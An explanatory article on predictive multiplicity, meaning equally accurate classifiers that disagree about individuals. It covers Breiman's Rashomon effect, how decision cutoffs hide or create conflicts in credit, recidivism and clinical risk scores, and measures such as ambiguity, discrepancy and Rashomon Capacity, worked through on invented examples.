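# Predictive multiplicity: how yes-or-no outputs hide disagreement between equally accurate models

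## Scores, cutoffs and equally accurate models

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models predict an outcome about equally well overall but give the same person conflicting predictions. A model is a rule that uses facts about a person to predict, for example, whether they will repay a loan, reoffend after prison or turn out to have a disease. A computer usually fits the rule to past records. Banks, courts and hospitals normally use only one model, so anyone who receives an output such as "denied" or "high risk" cannot tell whether an equally accurate model would have produced the opposite. Statisticians knew of the effect by 2001, but its current name dates from 2020.

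### From application to verdict

A woman applies for a credit card. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes how lenders score such applications. Its text dates from March 2007. The lender or an outside firm has already taken a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. Analysts have then looked for the facts that best separate the good accounts from the bad. Each of the woman's answers, such as her income or her years with the same employer, earns points, which add up to her credit score. FICO scores, the best known in the US, run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk.

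A total of 680 only ranks her against other people. To estimate her probability of default, the lender checks how often past borrowers with similar totals defaulted. In machine learning, "score" commonly means this kind of estimate, a number between 0 and 1 that a model gives for the probability of an outcome. Suppose her score in this sense is 0.23, an estimated 23% chance of default.

The lender has also fixed a cutoff, the score at which the output switches from one category to the other. If the cutoff is 0.20, her score is above it and the system returns "deny". This is the verdict, the categorical output that remains once the lender has applied the cutoff. The cutoff does not depend on the applicant. According to the FDIC, a bank chooses it by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses, and a bank that wants to grow may relax it. Some banks have an employee review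 applications whose scores fall within a set band. Without such a band, applicants with scores of 0.23 and 0.70 both get "deny".

### What an accuracy figure leaves open

The lender probably chose this model because it did best on some measure of performance. The simplest measure is the error rate, the share of people for whom the verdict turns out wrong; accuracy is the share for whom it is right. Other common measures are calculated from the scores themselves, before any cutoff is applied. For log-loss, each person's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and the penalties are averaged. If someone defaults, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, while a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of all pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter in which the defaulter has the higher score.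 Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

A model is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 20% of the people with scores near 0.2 default. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, measure calibration by sorting people into bins by score and finding the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual default rate. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more people.

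All four are averages over many people (over pairs of people, for AUC), so two models can have the same average and still differ on individuals. Suppose two models each get 30 of the same 100 people wrong. With only two possible verdicts, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and disagree when only one is wrong. If they share s errors, they disagree on 60 − 2s people. With both error rates at 30%, they therefore disagree on 60 people if they share no errors, 40 if they share 10, and none if they share all 30.

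*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) contains a small example in which disagreement is as large as the error rates allow. It has 100 data points, which can stand for people, with 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no features. The outcome occurs for people who have exactly one of the features. The models are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a cutoff. This amounts to drawing a straight line on a plot of the two features and predicting the outcome for everyone on one side. No line can separate the 50 people with the outcome from the 50 without it. At most 75 predictions can be correct, and four different sets of predictions reach that number.

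| Features | People | Actual outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| 0, 1 | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| 1, 0 | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 1, 1 | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

Each model is wrong about a different row, so any two disagree on 50 people. In each row, one model differs from the other three, which means that all 100 people's verdicts depend on which model the developer picked. The developer cannot use the error rate to choose, because it is 25% for all four. Marx and colleagues point out that the usual methods of breaking ties by expected performance on new data would not help either.

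The example is deliberately extreme. A kind of model that could respond to the combination of the two features would classify all 100 people correctly, eliminating the conflict. But that would change the problem. The conflict remains as long as the data, the kind of model and its constraints stay the same.

### Breiman's essay and the film

The statistician Leo Breiman had already made this observation in 2001 in *Statistical Modeling*, an essay on the "two cultures" of his field. One culture assumes an equation for how nature produced the data and fits it. The other treats nature as a black box and judges an algorithm by how well it predicts. Breiman (2001) thought that statisticians relied far too heavily on the first, and he named one of his arguments after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film. In the film, four people witness an incident in which someone dies. In court they report the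 same facts but give very different accounts of what happened.

Breiman used the term Rashomon Effect for the fact that many different equations often fit the same data with about the same error. He gave the example of searching 30 variables for the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many may come within 1% of the best. He printed three such equations as an illustration. Together they use 14 different variables. Only x8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. The variables that seem to matter therefore depend on which equation is chosen. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that data modelers, Breiman's first culture, would have no way to determine which model generated the data.

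More flexible models behaved the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the data and regrew a decision tree, he could get quite a different tree with almost the same error on test data. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data. A neural network learns by adjusting a large set of weights step by step from random starting values, and he changed only those values between runs. The 100 runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He described the experiment in two sentences and did not count the cases on which the 32 networks disagreed, because he was concerned with the picture each one gave of the data.

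Two decades later, Hsu and Calmon (2022) updated the experiment in *Rashomon Capacity*, using larger networks for images, news text and sound recordings. Unlike the earlier work, they looked at individual cases, and found that networks with statistically indistinguishable performance gave some inputs very different scores.

### From explanations to verdicts

Breiman was concerned with explanation. If several models fit equally well but each gives a different account of the data, nobody should draw conclusions about the world from just one. Marx and colleagues noted that the use of models had changed since he wrote. Many are now built only to predict, and in lending or criminal justice those predictions affect individual people. One model may classify a defendant as likely to reoffend while another that performs equally well does not. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*,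 focus on justification. They argue that if an equally accurate model would have approved a rejected loan applicant, accuracy cannot justify applying the model that rejected her.

To make the worry measurable, one has to say what "equally accurate" means. The usual definition starts from a baseline model, the one that the developer would deploy, and an error tolerance, written ε, which is how much worse than the baseline another model may perform and still count as equally good. The Rashomon set is then the set of all models h of a given kind that stay within the tolerance of the baseline h₀:

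R(ε) = { h : error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε }

If the baseline has an error rate of 25% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model of that kind with an error rate of at most 26%. A problem exhibits predictive multiplicity if at least one model in the set makes a different prediction from the baseline for at least one person.

In the four-classifier example, the models conflict even at a tolerance of zero. Marx and colleagues still recommend a tolerance above zero, because a model that looks slightly worse on the training data may do better in deployment, and a developer could not defend excluding it over so small a gap. They suggest setting ε high enough that the set probably includes whichever model would perform best in deployment.

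Marx and colleagues call this set the ε-level set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call it the Rashomon set and compare each model's accuracy with that of a reference model, such as a flowchart that an emergency room uses to predict how severe an injury is. Others compare with the best model of the kind under study. More models qualify for the set when the reference model is less accurate.

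A large Rashomon set does not necessarily mean much conflict between its models. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying either one source of randomness at a time or all of them at once. On the three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights produced fewer networks close to the best one than changing the order of the training data did, but those networks disagreed more. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) likewise found many similarly accurate models without severe conflict over individual prisoners in Catalonia.

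The amount of disagreement also depends on how one counts it. Apicella and colleagues found that nearly equally accurate networks disagreed on up to roughly 50% of test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and typically on less than 20% in Fashion-MNIST, which has ten categories of clothing. The 50% figure includes every image on which any two networks in the set differ. Each network misclassified about 14% of the CIFAR-10 images, and two networks can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so no pair could have disagreed on much more than 28%.

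### Error, bias and differing reasons

Whether a verdict is wrong depends on what happens later, but a conflict between models already exists on the day of the decision. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but nobody can tell which in time to help the applicant. If the bank turns her down, it may never find out. The FDIC describes how lenders have to make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed. Models can also agree and all be wrong, as when they would all approve a borrower with a spotless record who loses her job a month later and can't repay.

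Greater accuracy lowers the maximum possible disagreement between models. Marx and colleagues prove that the baseline and any other model in the Rashomon set can disagree on a share of people no larger than twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. With ε at zero, that is 50 people in 100 for a baseline with 75% accuracy and 16 for one with 92%. Yet Black and colleagues argue that more accurate models can show more multiplicity in practice. Developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, and a more complex boundary between approval and denial can shift in more places when training changes slightly. The two claims are compatible because disagreement between real models can increase while staying below the maximum.

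Uncertainty about the outcome is also different from multiplicity. If an applicant is equally likely to repay or default, every good model may give her 0.5, so the models agree even though the outcome is uncertain. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes the two by which models each covers. Measures of uncertainty cover all possible models, including poor ones, whereas multiplicity concerns only those good enough that somebody might deploy them.

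Two lending models might each deny 20 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, but deny largely different people. Black and colleagues observe that when models differ in their individual predictions, the overall treatment of every demographic group often stays the same. An audit for group bias that compares only these rates can therefore find no problem even when many individual decisions depend on the choice of model. Conflicting predictions can also be more common in one group than another, but detecting this takes a separate measurement.

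Finally, models can agree on every verdict but for different reasons, which is closer to what troubled Breiman. Black and colleagues call this procedural multiplicity. They cite two credit-scoring models that make the same prediction on every data point, although one model's predictions are explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. An applicant rejected by one would also be rejected by the other, but the reason she hears depends on which model the lender happened to choose. This agreement may not last, because two models whose boundaries differ at all will disagree about some possible applicant, even if nobody like that has appeared in the data yet.

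## What a cutoff does to disagreement between models

Suppose a lender could run every model in the Rashomon set on the same applicant. Each model would give her a score, and the lender would compare every score with one cutoff, written t. Say that a score at or above t gives "high risk" and a lower one gives "low risk". If even her lowest score reaches t, every model returns "high risk". If even her highest falls short of t, every model returns "low risk". Otherwise the model with her lowest score returns "low risk" and the model with her highest returns "high risk". So the models give a person conflicting verdicts exactly when

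lowest score < t ≤ highest score.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues call the interval between these two scores the viable prediction range. They point out that the range may include scores that no model in the set produces, but the rule uses only the two ends. The rule works only if every model has the same cutoff. If a lender has a fixed number of loans to give out, the cutoff changes with the model.

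Models are more likely to disagree about a person when their scores for that person span a wide range, because more of the possible cutoffs fall inside it. But an institution normally uses one cutoff at a time, and the models disagree only if that cutoff lies inside the range. They can therefore all give the same output for a person whose scores differ enormously and opposite outputs for someone whose scores barely differ.

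### One verdict from very different scores

Watson-Daniels and colleagues use 400 artificial data points, half of which have the outcome, to show how yes-or-no predictions can hide disagreement. Their baseline model has a log-loss of 0.41, an AUC of 0.88 and a calibration error of 17%. A competing model has 0.42, 0.89 and 16%. The two models make the same yes-or-no prediction for every point. Yet the baseline gives one point a risk of 9.3% and the competitor gives it 40.0%, so with a cutoff of 20% they would have made different predictions for that point.

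Gaps of this size occur in patient data too. For *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026) trained models on Dutch general-practice records and varied only the performance measure used to select each model's settings. One patient's estimated risk of colorectal cancer ranged from 1.5% to 51% across models with similar AUCs. Even models whose scores correlated weakly with those of the reference model often classified more than 70% of patients the same way it did. But some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Two models that each flagged a random 20% of patients would agree on 68% of all patients, mostly those that neither flagged.

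Models can disagree about a person's risk without changing the verdict. *Predicting 5-year-olds mental health at birth* (2025) refitted its model on random resamples of the data. For a child with an original risk of 0.30, 95% of the refitted models gave a risk between 0.22 and 0.41. The cutoff for "high risk" was 0.08, far below this range, and the paper treats the stable category as reassuring. That is reasonable as long as people use only the category and the cutoff doesn't change. But *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* points out that predictions also guide how doctors counsel patients and how hospitals prioritize resources. Risks of 0.22 and 0.41 are quite different for those purposes.

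### Opposite verdicts from nearly equal scores

Hsu and Calmon worry that a cutoff can also exaggerate disagreement. If one model gives a person a score of 0.49 and another gives 0.51, a cutoff of 0.50 turns this trivial difference into opposite verdicts, so a count of conflicting verdicts overstates how much the models disagree. This happens more easily with more categories. With four categories and scores all close to 0.25, tiny differences decide which category scores highest, and four models can return four different answers.

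Changing the cutoff can also produce conflicting decisions from a single fixed model. The credit card applicant with a score of 0.23 is denied at a cutoff of 0.20 and approved at 0.25. Her estimated risk is the same in both cases, but the bank has changed its policy.

If two models' scores never differ by more than δ, the models can conflict only on people whose baseline score lies within δ of the cutoff, since the cutoff has to fall between the two scores. Even a small δ can therefore allow many conflicts if many people score near the cutoff. For example, if one model gives half of all applicants 0.499 and another gives them 0.501, the models agree almost perfectly on probabilities but conflict on half the applicants at a cutoff of 0.5. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) point out more generally in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* that models can approximately agree on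 nearly everyone's probability and still recommend different actions for a substantial part of the population.

Well-calibrated models can still disagree at a cutoff. Calibration is averaged over many people, so moving one person's score from 0.49 to 0.51 barely affects it, but the move changes that person's output if the cutoff is 0.5. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, Cavus (2026) recalibrated sets of models on nine credit datasets. Recalibration reduced disagreement where the models had been badly calibrated, but could increase both disagreement and calibration error where they were already well calibrated. Cavus attributes these increases to fitting noise in small samples.

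Conflicts tend to gather near the cutoff. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, refit a model on resampled data and calculate, for each patient, the share of refitted models that reverse the original classification. Ideally, this share is close to zero except for patients near the cutoff. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo averaged each prisoner's distance from the cutoff over all their models, ignoring direction, so a prisoner whom half the models placed far above the cutoff and half far below would have a large average distance. They found disagreement mainly among prisoners with small average distances, which suggests that most conflicts were between scores close to the cutoff.

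Even when one model scores a person close to the cutoff, however, a similarly accurate model may give a very different score. In a breast cancer dataset, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that for every patient with a baseline risk between 45% and 55%, another model with nearly the same AUC gave a risk that differed by at least 20 percentage points. Part of the reason is that logistic regression converts a weighted sum into a probability along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 0.50. A shift in the sum that raises a score from 0.50 to 0.62 would raise a score of 0.02 only to about 0.03.

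A cutoff can turn a small difference between models into a conflict and can hide a large one, and both effects appear in one set of patients. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five models to detect deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and applied a cutoff of 0.02. Three of the models had the same AUC, 0.84. They gave patient 195 scores of 0.011, 0.012 and 0.028, which fall on both sides of the cutoff but differ by less than two percentage points (though the highest is more than double the lowest). Patient 1142's scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 across the five models, but all were above the cutoff, so the yes-or-no outputs agreed. The 0.03 came from a poorly calibrated random forest with an AUC of 0.81, which a strict error tolerance would exclude. Ordinary logistic regression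 and the neural network gave this patient 0.36 and 0.37.

### Three models and four people

In the invented example below, three models that perform equally well score the same four people. The spread is each person's highest score minus their lowest, and the verdicts are listed in the order of the models.

| Person | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Spread | Verdicts at 0.50 | Verdicts at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
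| A | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.03 | low, high, low | high, high, high |
| B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.31 | low, low, low | low, high, low |
| C | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.37 | high, high, high | high, high, high |
| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 | low, high, low | low, high, high |

At a cutoff of 0.50, the models disagree about A and about D. Each model gives A and D the same verdict, although D's spread is twenty times A's. The models all agree on B and all agree on C, even though both cases have spreads more than ten times A's. Someone who saw only these verdicts would group A and D as the contested cases and have no reason to look at B or C.

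At a cutoff of 0.30, the people in conflict are B and D. The scores have not changed, but A's three scores now all lie above the cutoff and B's lie on both sides of it. The share of people in conflict is still two in four, so a report that gave only the share would show no change. C is not in conflict at either cutoff but would be at 0.60.

### Two losses of information

An institution that uses Model 1 with a cutoff of 0.50 tells person D "low risk". The institution discarded the other models' scores of 0.80 and 0.45 when it chose Model 1, then discarded Model 1's score of 0.20 when it applied the cutoff.

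Printing the probability next to the verdict would show D how far her score of 0.20 lies from the cutoff, but not how the other models score her. It may even mislead her, because 0.20 looks more settled than A's 0.49, yet across the three models A's score hardly changes while D's varies by 0.60. Had the institution chosen Model 2, it would have printed 0.80 for D, which looks just as settled in the opposite direction.

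The same problem affects the score bands that some banks use to select cases for review by an employee. A band from 0.45 to 0.55 includes A under all three models but D only under Model 3.

A report could instead show how many of the three models classify each case as high risk. This would restore the information lost by choosing a single model, but not the information lost by applying a cutoff to the scores. At a cutoff of 0.50, the reports for A and D would both read "one of three models predicts high risk", and readers couldn't tell that the models' scores for A are close together. Restoring both kinds of information requires reporting the scores from several models, or at least their range.

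### Undecided models and divided models

Suppose every model gives person E a score of 0.5, while half the models give person F 0.1 and the other half give F 0.9. Both people's scores average 0.5. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares E's case to several doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and F's case to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

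The uncertainty in E's case is aleatoric, meaning that it is about the outcome. About half of people with E's recorded features have the outcome, and more records of the same kind would not change that, though a new kind of information might. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from only its price and floor area. Many houses with the same price and area differ in whether they sell in that time, and adding the location explains much of the difference.

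The uncertainty in F's case is about the model, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Most of the models are confident, but the data and the developer's choices have not determined which to believe. More records of people like F might determine this.

A common way to separate the two uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable a yes-or-no outcome is. It is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain. The entropy of the average score gives the total uncertainty, the average of the models' own entropies gives the part that concerns the outcome, and the remainder is the part that concerns the model:

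- Person E: 1 bit in total = 1 bit about the outcome + 0 about the model
- Person F: 1 bit in total = 0.47 bits about the outcome + 0.53 about the model

Without the subtraction, multiplicity would be the entropy of the average score over the Rashomon set, and E and F would both have a multiplicity of 1 bit, although the models agree completely about E. Ganesh and colleagues temporarily use this definition when they compare multiplicity with uncertainty.

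Verdicts make the distinction harder to see in another way. At a cutoff of 0.50, every model returns "high risk" for E. The verdicts for F split evenly, even though each model's score for F is fairly far from 0.50.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the remainder in the entropy calculation can attribute all the uncertainty to the model in a case where no amount of training data would reduce it. Young also shows that disagreement within a group of trained models depends on how they were trained, and that it can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains. According to Heiss and colleagues, training each model on a different resample should produce more disagreement than training all of them on the full data. So a wide spread in a person's scores is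 good evidence that the choice of model matters for that person, but the scores may be close only because the models share the same weakness.

### How the costs of errors set the cutoff

Many classifiers use 0.50 by default, which makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the cutoff from the costs. Let p be the applicant's probability of default. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive, here denying someone who would have repaid, and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, approving someone who defaults. If correct verdicts cost nothing, denial has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and approval has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Denial is at least as cheap when

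p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If both kinds of error cost the same, the cutoff is 0.50. The German credit dataset, a standard test for lending models, comes with a cost of 5 for approving a bad customer and 1 for rejecting a good one, so the cutoff is 1/6, or about 0.17. Elkan argues that the two costs of denial should be equal, because a bank that denies a loan has the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, but in the dataset they are 0 and 1. Correcting this changes the bank's totals but not the cutoff. If a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 5 and a denial brings in nothing, the break-even probability of default is still 1/6.

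The formula also works in reverse, from a cutoff to the ratio of harms it implies. A cutoff of 0.02 for deep vein thrombosis is rational if missing a clot is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Yusufujiang and colleagues chose such a low cutoff because a missed clot can kill. A cutoff of 0.10, at which a doctor might consider prescribing a statin to prevent heart disease, implies a ratio of 9 to 1.

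Costs therefore help determine which people get conflicting decisions. At a cutoff of 1/6, the models disagree on the decision for only one of the four people in the table, B. D's scores still differ by 0.60, but all three are high enough to make denial the cheaper choice. The hidden disagreement about D is harmless for a lender that uses the scores only to approve or deny at this cutoff.

Error costs also determine how much a conflict matters to the institution. The difference in expected cost between the two verdicts is the distance from p to the cutoff, multiplied by C_FP + C_FN. If each error costs 1 and the cutoff is 0.50, Model 2's score of 0.51 for A makes the wrong verdict only 0.02 more expensive than the right one, so the lender is nearly indifferent. For D, the same model's score of 0.80 makes the wrong verdict 0.60 more expensive. It is fair to say that the cutoff exaggerates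 the models' disagreement about A, but she still either gets the loan or doesn't, so a conflict over 0.02 has the same consequences for her as one over 0.60.

A lender can use the formula to set a cutoff, but not to choose between 0.20 and 0.80 as D's probability, because the formula assumes that p is correct. The costs are also often disputed. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* notes that reliable cost data are hard to collect and that costs may differ between healthcare systems. In 2013 two American heart associations lowered the accepted cutoffs for preventing cardiovascular disease, and a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised the cutoff. Each change can create conflicts for some patients and remove them for others without anyone retraining a model.

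Costs can vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent purchase loses its full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and refusing a purchase gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was not. Refusing is the better choice when the probability of fraud is above about 0.15 for a $100 purchase and about 0.04 for a $1,000 one. If models' estimates of that probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, they would disagree about whether to refuse the $100 purchase but all refuse the $1,000 one.

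Results from experiments with a fixed cutoff may therefore not hold at other cutoffs. Cavus, for example, used a cutoff of 0.50 for all nine credit datasets. A lender with a cutoff of 0.17 could find more or less disagreement between models, and the disagreement could affect different applicants.

### Low, medium and high risk

Many systems sort people into more than two groups. RisCanvi, the tool that Singh and Castillo studied, uses cutoffs to assign prisoners to low, medium or high risk, and prison staff use these levels in evaluations that inform parole decisions. Three levels require two cutoffs, and models disagree about a person's level if either cutoff falls within the range of scores they give that person. If both do, one model can return "low" while another returns "high".

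With cutoffs at 0.30 and 0.60, the people in the table fare as follows:

| Person | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | medium | medium | medium |
| B | low | medium | low |
| C | medium | high | high |
| D | low | high | medium |

The models now disagree about three of the four people, but the bands preserve some of the information that a single cutoff discarded. The models now agree about A, and D is the only person they place in all three bands. How much a one-band disagreement matters depends on how the institution treats people in each band. If medium-risk and high-risk prisoners receive the same treatment, the disagreement about C has no practical effect and only the cutoff at 0.30 matters.

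Adding a cutoff while keeping the old ones never reduces the number of people in conflict, but it divides the scale more finely, so a disagreement over neighboring bands means less. At the extreme, every score is its own category and almost everyone is in conflict. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the models' scores differed at least slightly for every person in all seven of their datasets. Anyone measuring conflict from scores therefore has to specify how large a difference counts.

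## How disagreement between models is measured

Measures of disagreement can compare the models' yes-or-no outputs or their scores, for one person or across a whole dataset. The same models can appear to agree almost completely on one measure and disagree widely on another.

Suppose a lender tests five models on ten past borrowers. The invented scores below are estimated probabilities of default, and the lender denies a loan if the score is 0.50 or higher. Scores in bold led to the wrong decision.

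| Borrower | Outcome | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | default | **0.20** | **0.25** | **0.15** | **0.20** | **0.30** |
| Ben | repaid | **0.52** | **0.51** | **0.53** | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Cleo | default | **0.20** | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.30** | **0.38** |
| Dev | repaid | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.35 | **0.55** |
| Emil | repaid | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.65** | 0.25 | 0.35 |
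| Fay | default | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | **0.45** | 0.58 |
| Gus | repaid | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Hana | repaid | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Ivo | default | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| June | repaid | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each of the five models misclassifies three of the ten borrowers, so all five belong to the Rashomon set even at an error tolerance of zero. In this example, they are the only models in the set.

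### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues proposed two measures that use verdicts and describe a dataset. Ambiguity is the share of people whose verdict at least one model in the set would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that could change if the lender replaced the baseline with one other model. For n people, with h₀ as the baseline and 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

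ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the position of "max". For ambiguity, different models can change different people's predictions, whereas for discrepancy a single model has to produce all the changes. Discrepancy can therefore never exceed ambiguity.

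In the example, at least one model contradicts the baseline for each of Ben, Cleo, Dev, Emil and Fay, so ambiguity is 0.5. But each alternative model changes only two verdicts (M1 changes Cleo's and Dev's), so discrepancy is 0.2.

Marx and colleagues regard ambiguity as the share of people who could contest their prediction because it depends on the choice of model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also interpret it as the share of cases in which a system would give no prediction if it withheld one whenever any model in the set disagreed. Discrepancy is more useful to a lender who is considering a replacement model and wants to know how many customers the switch could affect.

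Discrepancy depends on which model is the baseline. If the lender had deployed M2, switching to M3 would change four verdicts, and discrepancy would be 0.4. Ambiguity would still be 0.5, because the models disagree about the same borrowers whichever one is deployed.

A variant called obscurity replaces the worst case with an average. Cavus calculates, for each person, the share of the other models that contradict the best-performing one, then averages these shares. For the ten borrowers, with the baseline as the reference, obscurity is 0.2. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses "discrepancy" for the share of conflicting predictions about one person, so the term can refer to different measures in different papers.

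### Conflicts between scores

To apply the same two ideas to scores, Watson-Daniels and colleagues had to decide when two scores conflict. They introduce a deviation threshold, δ, and count a model's score as conflicting if it differs from the baseline's by at least δ. With g for a model that returns scores and g₀ for the baseline:

ambiguity(δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ max over g in R(ε) of |g(xᵢ) − g₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ ]

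discrepancy(δ) = max over g in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ |g(xᵢ) − g₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ ]

With δ at 0.20, the contested borrowers are Cleo, Emil and Gus, so ambiguity is 0.3. M1 changes the scores of Cleo and Gus by at least 0.20, and M2 does the same for Cleo and Emil, so discrepancy is 0.2. Compared with counting only verdicts, this adds Gus to the contested borrowers and removes Ben, Dev and Fay.

The result depends heavily on δ. At δ = 0.05, nine of the ten borrowers count as contested. The exception is Ben, even though the models give opposite yes-or-no outputs for him. Watson-Daniels and colleagues leave δ to be chosen for each application, because a gap that matters in a clinic may not matter in a recidivism assessment.

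The viable prediction range, from a person's lowest score in the set to the highest, needs neither δ nor a cutoff:

V(x) = [ min over g in R(ε) of g(x), max over g in R(ε) of g(x) ]

Cleo's scores range from 0.20 to 0.80 and Ben's from 0.48 to 0.53. The range can also show a disagreement that the score version of ambiguity does not count. Dev's scores range from 0.35 to 0.60, a difference of 0.25, but the baseline gives him 0.45 and no model differs from the baseline by more than 0.15. He therefore does not count as contested at a δ of 0.20, even though M1 and M3 differ by more than that.

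### Rashomon Capacity

Hsu and Calmon started from the other end, with a list of properties that any measure of multiplicity for one person should have. If there are c possible classes, they ask that:

- the value lies between 1 and c;
- it equals 1 only when all the models give the person identical scores;
- it equals c only when, for every class, some model gives that class a probability of 1;
- adding models never lowers it.

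Ambiguity and discrepancy do not have these properties. Hsu and Calmon's own measure, Rashomon Capacity, does. It uses scores and describes one person.

Channel capacity, C, is a measure from the theory of communication. In this case, a sender would transmit a message only by choosing one of the models, and the receiver would see only a class, drawn at random with the probabilities that the chosen model gives for, say, Cleo. If all the models give her the same probabilities, the receiver learns nothing about the sender's choice. If one model is certain that she will repay and another is certain that she will default, he can work out which of the two was chosen, which is one bit of information. C is the largest average number of bits the sender can convey by adjusting how often to choose each model.

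In symbols, Rashomon Capacity is 2 to the power C(x), where

C(x) = sup over w, inf over q, of Σₕ w(h) · D( h(x) ‖ q )

Here w(h) is the weight on model h, h(x) is its list of class probabilities for the person, and q is any such list. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when two lists are identical and positive otherwise. For given weights, the sum is smallest when q is the weighted average of the models' lists, so "inf" gives the models' weighted average divergence from that list. "Sup" is the largest value this divergence can take as the weights vary.

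For fixed weights, this spread equals the part of the uncertainty that concerns the model in the entropy calculation for persons E and F. For person F, to whom half the models gave 0.1 and half gave 0.9, that part was 0.53 bits. Equal weights already maximize the spread in this case, so F's Rashomon Capacity is 2^0.53, or about 1.44.

The link to entropy also explains why the values run from 1 to c. The spread equals the entropy of the average score minus the average entropy of the individual models' scores. This difference cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed log₂ c, the maximum entropy for c classes. C therefore lies between 0 and log₂ c, and 2^C lies between 1 and c. It reaches c only when every model with nonzero weight is certain of one class and the weight is split evenly among all c classes.

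Hsu and Calmon prove that at most c models, where c is the number of classes, are enough to determine one person's capacity, even if the Rashomon set is infinite. With two classes, these are the models at the two ends of the viable prediction range. For Cleo the ends are 0.20 and 0.80. Their average is 0.50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each end has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The difference is 0.28 bits, so Cleo's capacity is 2^0.28, or about 1.21.

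Capacity depends on where the scores fall as well as how widely they range, because a gap counts for more near 0 or 1 than in the middle. Ivo's scores span 0.80 to 0.95 and Dev's span 0.35 to 0.60, but both have a capacity of about 1.03. This weighting may not suit every decision. If a lender uses a cutoff of 0.50, all the models deny Ivo but give conflicting results for Dev, and the nearly equal capacities don't reflect that difference.

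The numbers also look small even when the disagreement is large. Two models that gave a person scores of 0.10 and 0.50 would produce only 1.11 on a scale that runs from 1 to 2. Hsu and Calmon advise that a value above 1.1 may mean a significant variation in scores. A reader who takes 1.21 to be "close to 1" will badly underestimate the disagreement about Cleo.

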